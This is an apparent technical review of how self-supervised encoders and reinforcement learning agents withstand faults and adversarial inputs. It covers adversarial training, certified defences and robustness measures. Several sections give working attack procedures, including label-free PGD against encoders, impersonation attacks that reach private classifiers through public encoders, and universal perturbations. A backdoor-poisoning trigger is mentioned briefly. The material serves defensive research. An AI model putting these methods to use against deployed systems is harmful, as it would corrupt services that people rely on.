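# Resilience of self-supervised and reinforcement learning systems to faults and adversarial inputs

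## Self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning, faults and attacks: the basic ideas

The resilience of a machine learning system is its ability to keep working when disturbed and to recover afterwards. The disturbance may be a deliberate attack, such as changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify an object it had recognised. It may also be an accidental fault, such as a memory chip flipping one bit of a stored number. Most of what researchers know about withstanding attacks comes from image classifiers, which learn from examples labelled by people. Self-supervised models, including large language models, learn from unlabelled data and are then used for many tasks. Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and reward, and each action they take affects the situations they face next. Research on both kinds of system took its first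 attacks and defences from work on classifiers.

### Learning with and without labels

A classifier learns from pairs of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, such as "truck". The network has adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$, and turns each input into a probability for every class. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures the error. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

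Self-supervised learning (SSL) uses this same machinery but creates the training task from the data itself. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) describes predicting future, missing or contextual information as a common strategy. In next-word prediction, the network reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The word that does follow is the label, so people don't have to label the text. Masked prediction hides some words of a sentence or patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in from the rest.

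Contrastive learning works by comparison instead. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described a system called SimCLR that became a standard example. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder turns each view into a representation, which is a vector of numbers, and a small extra network (the projection head, discarded after training) maps that vector to another one, $z$, on which the loss operates. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of other images serve as negatives. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

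$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_i^-)/\tau)}$$

Here $z^+$ comes from the other view of the same image, the $z_i^-$ come from $K$ negatives, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the loss in the same form, with the positive pair also in the denominator.

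InfoNCE converts the similarities of the true partner and $K$ other candidates into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the partner's probability. This is the cross-entropy of a classification problem whose classes are the candidates. For example, with $\tau = 0.5$, a partner with similarity 0.9 and two other candidates at 0.1 and −0.2, the partner gets a probability of 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If something lowers the partner's similarity to 0.1, its probability falls to 0.39 and the loss rises to 0.94. An attacker can therefore do harm without knowing any label, by making the representations of two views of one image less similar.

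The choice of views determines what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained with cropping alone could pick out the other view of the same picture almost perfectly and still learn poor representations. They conjectured that crops of one picture share a colour distribution, so matching colours is enough to solve the task. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut.

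After pretraining, other people reuse the encoder for downstream tasks that its makers may not have foreseen. The method that takes the least computation is a linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights on the new task. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a linear probe on SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a supervised ResNet-50, a network of standard size. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still used the linear probe as a standard evaluation. However, a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear classifier can use. When van den Oord and colleagues classified speech sounds from frozen representations, a linear classifier scored 64.6% and a classifier with one hidden layer scored 72.5%. The choice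 of method matters for resilience because a linear probe leaves all the encoder's weaknesses in place, while fine-tuning may alter them.

### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent acts again. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the MDP assumes the observation fully reveals the environment's state. When it does not, the process is a partially observed MDP. An attacker who tampers with a camera feed violates this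 assumption by changing what the agent observes without changing the environment's state.

The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value $V^\pi(s)$ as the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ as the expected return when the first action is fixed to $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. An agent with the Q-function of the best policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in every state.

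Q-learning, which *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) credits to Watkins and Dayan, estimates that best Q-function from experience. After each step from state $s$ by action $a$ to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The reward and the discounted next estimate add up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is 3.5 above the old estimate, and the agent moves a tenth of the way, to 2.35. Because the correction uses another estimate, the 5, the effect of a false reward spreads backward to every state from which the agent can reach the corrupted one.

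For small problems, a table can hold the estimates. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which often takes images as input and then has the same weaknesses as other image networks. Policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy's weights directly.

### Adversarial inputs and the defences against them

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually within a small bound, to make a model fail. The bound is most often on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the alteration, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

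This bound is standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the distances between those images give it some justification. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) cites a finding that training images of different classes lie more than 16/255 apart under the mild cropping and flipping used in supervised training. Permitted alterations therefore cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image, so the training data do not rule out a classifier that labels every altered image correctly.

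To find a damaging change, most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). Training computes how the loss varies with the weights; PGD holds the weights still and computes how the loss varies with the input. It then moves every pixel value one small step in whichever direction raises the loss, puts any value that has left the permitted range back at the edge, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

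Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the operation that returns the input to the permitted range. This kind of attack is white-box because it needs the model's weights. A black-box attacker works only from the model's outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a method of defence. They posed training as a problem with two nested parts:

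$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs, and the combined procedure is called adversarial training. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so in practice PGD approximates it, and the strength of the defence is limited by how well PGD searches for the worst change.

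The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues are now of historical interest, but they show that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images and that robustness is hard to measure. A wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. Their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, and the same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy measured under a given attack is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. Many published defences have failed against better attacks, which is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test.

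A certificate removes the dependence on the attacker's skill. It is a proof that no change within a stated bound can push performance below a stated level. Randomized smoothing, the method that scaled to large networks, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times over, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change for any alteration of $\ell_2$ length (ordinary straight-line distance) below

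$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent answers under noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Since sampling gives only estimates of the two probabilities, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

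On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. The bound commonly used for attacks allows a change of 8/255 to every colour value, which in a 224 × 224 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 12, far outside either radius. The proof is sound, but it covers a much smaller set of changes than this bound allows. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have since applied smoothing to reinforcement learning policies too.

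### Where disturbances enter

Altered inputs are one of several ways that disturbances can reach a learning system. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint review by Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), sorts disturbances into attacks, faults and drift, where drift is a change in the world that leaves the training data out of date. Sorting disturbances by where they enter the system is more useful for choosing a defence, because a defence at one point of entry does not protect the others.

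| Point of entry | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adversarial input | Noise, or inputs unlike the training data |
| Training data | Poisoning, including backdoors | Wrong labels, missing values |
| Reward | Falsified feedback | A mistake in the reward function |
| Weights and memory | Bit flips that an attacker induces | Radiation, supply-voltage swings, worn parts |
| Sensors and actuators | Fake signals, altered motor commands | A frozen reading, a weak motor |
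| Environment | An opponent who exploits the agent | Changed friction, new conditions |

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the reward so that the learned model is faulty. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, appears in the input. The input row and the sensor row overlap, since a fake signal to a camera ends up as an altered input. But an attacker who works through the camera has far less control over individual pixels than one who edits the image file.

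A fault is an unintended or induced error in hardware, sensors or actuators. Moskalenko and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, such as a memory line stuck at 0, from transient faults, which are temporary and make up the vast majority of faults in modern digital hardware. Many faults have no effect because the system does not use the damaged part, but others have drastic effects. For example, in the common 32-bit number format, flipping one particular bit changes a weight of 0.5 to roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

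Reinforcement learning agents are exposed at every point listed in the table. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), describes attacks ranging from changes to the agent's whole observation at each time step to an opponent who only moves around in the same environment, with no access to the agent's input or weights.

### Robustness and resilience

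Robustness is the ability to maintain performance during a disturbance. Resilience includes robustness, along with the ability to detect the disturbance, degrade gradually, recover and adapt. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but Moskalenko and colleagues object to this. They divide the handling of a disturbance into four stages, taken from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters.

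Preparation takes place before anything goes wrong, when engineers assess risks, remove known weaknesses, install detectors and keep backups. During absorption, the disturbance strikes and the system holds up as well as it can. If some loss is unavoidable, a well-designed system degrades gracefully, giving up lesser services to protect its core function, perhaps by stepping down through reduced modes that its designers ranked in advance. Recovery restores what the system lost, as quickly and with as few resources as possible. Adaptation changes the system so that it copes better with future disturbances.

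For example, a delivery robot's camera might begin to fail. Its engineers have fitted a second camera and a monitor that compares the two images (preparation). When the images disagree, the robot slows to walking pace (absorption), then switches to the good camera and resumes normal speed (recovery). Later, the engineers retrain the policy on images with the same defect (adaptation). A second robot might slow down just as much but stay slow until someone collects it. Both robots would score the same on a test of robustness during the failure.

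Adversarial training and randomized smoothing act at the absorption stage, as do most of the defences that researchers have measured. Moskalenko and colleagues found that studies very rarely consider more than one property of resilience. Recovery in particular needs its own measures, such as the time a system takes to regain its former performance.

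## What a robustness result for a classifier assumes

Researchers usually sum up the robustness of an image classifier in one figure, such as "60% robust accuracy at 8/255". This means that for 60% of the test images, the classifier gives the correct label to the image itself and to every altered version within that bound. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, define the complement of this figure, the robust error, as

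$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\left(\exists\, x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq y\right)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the image $x$. A single version that fools the classifier makes the whole image count as an error.

Published robustness figures are usually only upper limits, because an untested attack might lower them. Even an exact figure would depend on five assumptions, each of which can fail outside classification.

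| Assumption | Self-supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A label decides whether the attack succeeded | Fails | Fails |
| The task at test is the task trained for | Fails | Holds if environment and reward stay the same |
| Each input is judged alone | Fails in contrastive training, holds for a frozen encoder | Fails |
| The data do not depend on the model's outputs | Holds for images, fails for a language model that reads its own text | Fails |
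| Training is over | Fails if someone fine-tunes the encoder | Fails if the agent goes on learning |

### Where the assumptions fail

An encoder outputs a vector, and there is no correct vector to compare it with. An attacker can change the vector, but how large a change is harmful depends on how the vector is later used. Suppose an encoder represents an image as (0.1, 5), and a linear probe classifies an image as a truck whenever the first number is positive. Subtracting 0.2 from the first number changes the classification, but adding 4 to the second does not. Robust accuracy is therefore defined only for an encoder together with a task and a classifier.

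A policy has no label either, since two different actions may lead to the same return. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classifiers, where an attack aims to change a single prediction, with agents, which have to keep collecting reward despite disturbances all along their path. The return can replace the label, but it is a quantity rather than a right-or-wrong outcome, so a result has to state how much return the attack removed.

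A defence trained into an encoder can fail almost completely when an attack targets the task the encoder is used for. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) took DINO, a self-supervised encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it with DeACL, a method that keeps the representations of altered images close to those of the originals. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, the encoder classified 91% of clean images correctly, and 73% after an attack that shifted the representation as far as possible within a bound of 8/255. Under a PGD attack aimed at the CIFAR-10 labels, with the same bound, it classified only 2% correctly. In depth estimation, the error rose from 0.68 on clean images to 0.92 under the representation attack and 1.71 under an attack on the depth estimates themselves.

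The defence did somewhat better on STL-10, with 23% under the label-based attack. STL-10 is a subset of ImageNet, and Kowalczuk and colleagues had used ImageNet for the fine-tuning. They suspect that the defence failed on the other data sets because those differ from ImageNet. The makers of an encoder can't rule out such a mismatch, because they don't know what data its users will have.

A robustness result for a classifier assumes that each input can be judged alone. This assumption fails during contrastive training because the loss for one image depends on the negatives it is compared with, so an attacker who alters one image also changes the loss of others. The assumption holds again after pretraining, when a frozen encoder processes each image separately.

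A robustness result for a classifier assumes that the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. This assumption does not hold for an agent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. A tester could record observations from normal operation, attack each one, and count how often the policy still picks the same action. That figure would cover only the states that an undisturbed agent visits. One successful attack may take the agent to a state it has never visited, and the recorded data give no guarantee about its behaviour there.

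The bound also has a justification for CIFAR-10 that it lacks for agents, which is that a classifier could in principle withstand every permitted change. Schott and colleagues point out that some attacks on an agent make the task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to the attack. They add that an agent training under a strong attack may never reach a reward, which leaves it with no signal to learn from.

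Finally, a robustness figure applies only to the weights that were tested, and fine-tuning changes them. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one, none adversarially trained. With frozen encoders and linear probes, the supervised model's average accuracy over several image-recognition data sets fell from 74.6% to 31.2% under attack, while that of the best self-supervised model, MoCo v3, fell from 80.5% to 40.3%. The gap narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. The scores under attack are averages over different kinds of attack, including single perturbations reused for every image. Standard self-supervised encoders scored 0% under the label-based PGD of Kowalczuk and colleagues, so the self-supervised advantage may depend on the strength of the attack.

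Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a pretrained model's weaknesses. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared pretraining is strongly associated with an attack made on one detector also succeeding on another. This suggests that detectors keep sensitivities from their pretrained encoder, although the study did not measure their representations directly.

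### Three objectives side by side

The attacker's problem takes a different form for each kind of system.

| System | What the attacker solves | What damage is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | The correct label $y$ |
| Encoder | $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2$ | The encoder's own output on the clean input |
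| Policy | $\min_{\xi \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$ | The rewards in the environment |

In the last row, $\xi$ is the attacker's rule for interfering at each step, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of rules the attacker may use, and the expectation is over episodes in which the policy $\pi$ acts under that interference. If the attacker may alter only the agent's observations, the result is a state-adversarial MDP.

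A defender can minimise the encoder objective perfectly by mapping every image to the same vector. This vector never shifts, but it carries no information about the image. Defences therefore add a term that keeps the representation informative. DeACL, for example, penalises distance from the original encoder's representations.

How many failures an attack finds also depends on its objective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 78.5% accuracy on clean images. Maximising InfoNCE, with the usual projection head and image distortions, reduced accuracy to 70.3%. Maximising the shift in representation reduced it to 33.2%, and maximising cross-entropy with the true labels reduced it to 0.8%. An evaluator who has no labels and uses one of the weaker attacks will report far more robustness than the system has.

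An attacker can treat each image separately when attacking a classifier, but attacking a policy requires planning, because the interference that reduces reward most now may not reduce it most over the episode. A small change that leads the agent towards a dead end can do more damage than an obvious mistake it recovers from.

### Two hundred decisions in a row

Suppose a policy under attack makes each decision correctly with probability 0.99, and an episode has 200 decisions. If errors are independent, the probability that all 200 are correct is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. Per-decision accuracy that would be excellent for a classifier therefore seems to leave the agent making at least one error in about 87% of episodes.

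This figure can be much too pessimistic, because many states tolerate a wrong action. A robot that turns left too early in an open room can turn back. If an agent makes 200 independent decisions, each correct with probability 0.99, it makes two errors on average, and the probability of five or fewer is about 0.98. If it can still complete the task after any five errors, it succeeds in nearly every episode.

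Accuracy per decision can also greatly overstate an agent's robustness. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. Away from the bridge, an attacker can remove almost all the information from the agent's observations and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same interference makes crossing virtually impossible. Suppose the crossing depends on one decision out of 200, and an attacked policy always gets that decision wrong and the others right. Its accuracy per decision is 99.5%, higher than before, but it fails in every episode.

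Independence between errors is an assumption that an attacker has good reason to violate. If we know only that each decision is correct with probability 0.99, the probability that all 200 decisions in an episode are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if one episode in a hundred contains all the errors, and 0 if every episode contains at least one. We can't resolve this uncertainty from per-decision accuracy without also knowing which states are critical and how errors cluster, so to show that a policy is robust we have to measure or bound its return directly.

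### Do weaknesses depend on the training method?

Attacks on classifiers would be a good test of other systems if every training method produced the same weaknesses, and one influential account of adversarial examples gives some reason to expect this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain non-robust features, faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary photographs. On this account, an attack on one network often works on another because both have learned the same patterns.

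Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, replied that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, the kind that survive an attack. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the new network's 88 percentage points of accuracy. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns, which would make them hard to separate cleanly.

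Li and colleagues tested the account on self-supervised learning. They created images carrying only the non-robust features of a supervised network and trained four models on them: a supervised model, a contrastive model, a masked-image model and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They then divided each model's linear-probe accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this ratio was 0.645 for supervised learning and 0.141 for the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for contrastive learning was 0.433 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones.

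The reverse test gave a similar but less uniform result. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive model gave 60.0% accuracy in contrastive training and 18.7% in supervised training, where guessing gives 10%. Features from a masked-image model were hardly useful to any method, including its own (22.2%). Adversarial images made on one supervised network also fooled other supervised architectures but seldom fooled models trained in a different way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to a training method, not real features of the images.

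That conclusion depends partly on the definition of a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it correlates with the label, while Li and colleagues call it truly useful only if it works across training methods, so a pattern can satisfy one definition and not the other. The low accuracy also has another possible explanation. Most of the visible content in Li and colleagues' non-robust images came from unrelated photographs, and training without labels does little to make a model ignore that content in favour of a faint pattern. Contrastive training also blurs images and distorts their colours, which may erase the pattern. In that case, low accuracy would show that self-supervised models don't pick up these features, but not that the features carry no information.

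No published work seems to rebut Li and colleagues directly, but Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* that perturbations built only from self-supervised encoders often fooled supervised networks on ImageNet, under a larger perturbation bound. The separation between training methods is therefore not absolute and probably depends on the attack.

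Non-robust features don't always help even supervised classifiers. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the robust network was right on 2,140. After fine detail was filtered out, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of those 2,140 correctly. Some improvement was inevitable because it had originally got all of them wrong, but the result fits the idea that faint patterns sometimes mislead a network even without an attacker.

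When testing an encoder, it is safest to treat its resistance to attacks copied from a supervised model as weak evidence of robustness. Robust training data don't transfer well either. When Li and colleagues trained models on images that kept only the robust features of a supervised classifier, accuracy under a strong attack at 4/255 was 3.5% for supervised learning and 0.2% for the worst of the four methods.

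### What carries over

Gradient attacks need only a quantity that varies smoothly with the input, so PGD works as readily on a representation as on a classification loss. An attacker can also use PGD on a policy network, although finding the worst sequence of changes is harder than finding one bad change. The min-max formulation also applies, with the attacker's problem from the table above as the inner problem.

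Randomized smoothing applies to encoders and policies with restrictions. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns the most frequent answer when noise is added to the input. It can certify a classifier attached to an encoder, but not the encoder's representation, which takes continuous values and has no most frequent answer. For a policy with a fixed set of actions, it can certify one choice of action, but this does not solve the problem of 200 decisions in a row.

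The most encouraging result for self-supervised learning is that of Carmon and colleagues, who argued that robustness is largely a matter of stability, and that learning to give the same answer on nearby inputs shouldn't need labels. Their training loss makes this explicit:

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\right)$$

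The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, weighted by $\beta$, compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered images using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second term doesn't use the label $y$.

They first proved the point in a simplified model with two classes of Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions. If $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for fair ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy requires roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many, but the extra examples can be unlabelled. They then trained an ordinary classifier on labelled images, used its predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones, and trained a robust classifier on both. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier network trained with this kind of loss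 on the labelled images alone.

A second experiment measured directly how much the labels helped. On photographs of house numbers, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images.

However, labels remained important elsewhere in the procedure. The first classifier learned from them, and for CIFAR-10 a classifier trained on labelled data also selected the unlabelled images. With 8,000 labels, Carmon and colleagues beat their fully supervised baseline, which used 50,000, but they knew throughout which ten classes the network had to distinguish. A self-supervised encoder has no such list, and Çağatan and colleagues note that adversarial training without any labels has so far performed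 worse than supervised adversarial training.

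## Adversarial inputs against self-supervised encoders

An attacker can damage an encoder's output without having labels or knowing how the encoder will be used. The attack requires only a distance between representations, which anyone with the encoder's weights can compute. Many widely used image encoders have public weights.

### Attacking an image without a label

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, adapted PGD to encoders by replacing the classification loss with a distance $d$ between representations. In an untargeted attack, the attacker pushes an image's representation away from where it started. The attacker records $f(x)$, the representation of the clean image, and then adds a small random change to every pixel value. Without this random start the attack would stall, because the distance from an image to itself is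 zero and the gradient there gives no direction to follow. The rest is ordinary PGD, with steps that increase the distance instead of the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_{x^t} \, d\left(f(x^t), f(x)\right)\right)$$

In a targeted attack, or impersonation, the attacker pulls the representation towards that of another image $x_j$. The only changes are a minus sign and a different reference point:

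$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t - \eta \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_{x^t} \, d\left(f(x^t), f(x_j)\right)\right)$$

If $x$ is a photograph of a cat and $x_j$ is a photograph of a dog, the result still looks like a cat to a person, but the encoder gives it nearly the same representation as $x_j$.

Raw distance is a poor measure of an attack's success, since a shift of 3 units may be huge for one encoder and trivial for another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compared each shift with the distances between randomly chosen pairs of clean images. They tested six self-supervised encoders and a supervised ResNet-50. One of the self-supervised encoders, PixPro, seemed far more robust than the rest only when the untargeted attack was stopped too early. After five steps, its typical shift exceeded only 14% of the distances between random pairs, compared with 44% to 81% for the other self-supervised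 encoders. After fifty steps, the figure was 99.9% for all seven networks, so an altered image typically lay further from its original than almost any two unrelated photographs lie from each other.

### Reaching private models through a public encoder

A company may keep its classifier secret but build it on a public encoder. Its system then computes $g(f(x))$, where the attacker knows $f$ and not $g$. If the attacker could make $f(\hat{x})$ equal to $f(x_j)$ exactly, then $g(f(\hat{x}))$ would equal $g(f(x_j))$ for every possible $g$, and the secrecy of $g$ would be no protection. Real attacks only come close to the target. If the output of $g$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the representation, then

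$$\lVert g(f(\hat{x})) - g(f(x_j)) \rVert \le K \, \lVert f(\hat{x}) - f(x_j) \rVert$$

so a small remaining gap is enough unless $g$ changes sharply near the target.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained a linear probe on each encoder and kept the images it classified correctly. They then altered each cat image to match a dog image's representation, and each dog image to match a cat's, without using the probe in the attack. On MoCoV2, a contrastive encoder, three attack steps fooled the probe on 34% of images and fifty steps on 76%. Fifty-step rates across the six encoders ranged from MoCoV2's 76% to 91%. Their example attack images use a perturbation bound of about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, so success rates at the usual bound may be lower.

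An attacker can also prepare a single perturbation in advance and add it to every image. A universal perturbation of this kind solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ d\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right) \right]$$

The attacker adds the same $\delta$ to a batch of images, averages the gradients, updates $\delta$ and repeats with another batch. Pixel changes that strengthen the attack on one image but weaken it on another tend to cancel in the average, which leaves the changes that disturb the encoder on most images. Since the objective doesn't depend on a downstream task, the same $\delta$ can harm a classifier, a search engine and a depth estimator that share the encoder. Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations (PAP) and AdvEncoder are two attacks of this type, both designed for attackers who don't know the downstream task.

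Universal perturbations usually do less damage than perturbations made for each image, but they are still effective. In ImageNet tests by Çağatan and colleagues, universal perturbations removed about half the accuracy of a supervised network and less than 40% of the accuracy of MoCoV3, a later version of MoCoV2. Perturbations made for each image removed 54% of MoCoV3's accuracy.

### Breakaway risk and overlap risk

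To measure robustness without choosing a task, Petrov and Kwiatkowska asked whether an attack can make an encoder confuse two images. Their breakaway risk is the probability that an image, after the permitted change that moves its representation furthest, lies closer to some other random image than to its own original:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\left[ d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x)) \right], \qquad \hat{x} = \arg\max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} d(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$$

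Overlap risk concerns impersonation in both directions. Let $x \to x'$ stand for the permitted version of $x$ whose representation is closest to that of $x'$. The overlap risk is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\left[ d(f(x), f(x' \to x)) < d(f(x), f(x \to x')) \right]$$

Two images overlap, in other words, when $x'$ disguised as $x$ is closer to $x$ than $x$ disguised as $x'$ is.

For example, suppose representations are points on a line, with image A at 0, B at 7 and C at 10, and an attack can shift any of them by up to 4. If the attack shifts A to 4, A is 4 from its original position, 3 from B and 6 from C. It has broken away towards B but not C, because only B is closer than its original position, so its breakaway risk over these two images is 1/2. A also overlaps with B, which can shift down to 3, but not with C, which can only shift down to 6.

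Neither measure depends on where a downstream classifier's boundary lies. If a linear probe separates A from C at 3, the attack that moves A to 4 changes its classification, although A and C don't overlap. But if A and B both show trucks, their overlap may do no harm. Breakaway risk also uses only the largest shift. If the largest shift took A to −5, where there are no other images, the measure would not capture the smaller shift to 4 that confuses A with B.

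Breakaway risk can also look small because it averages over random pairs. For MoCoV2 it was 0.25%, yet none of the 1,000 attacked images still had its own original as its nearest clean neighbour. In a collection of a million images, 0.25% would mean that 2,500 other images were closer to the attacked image than its original was.

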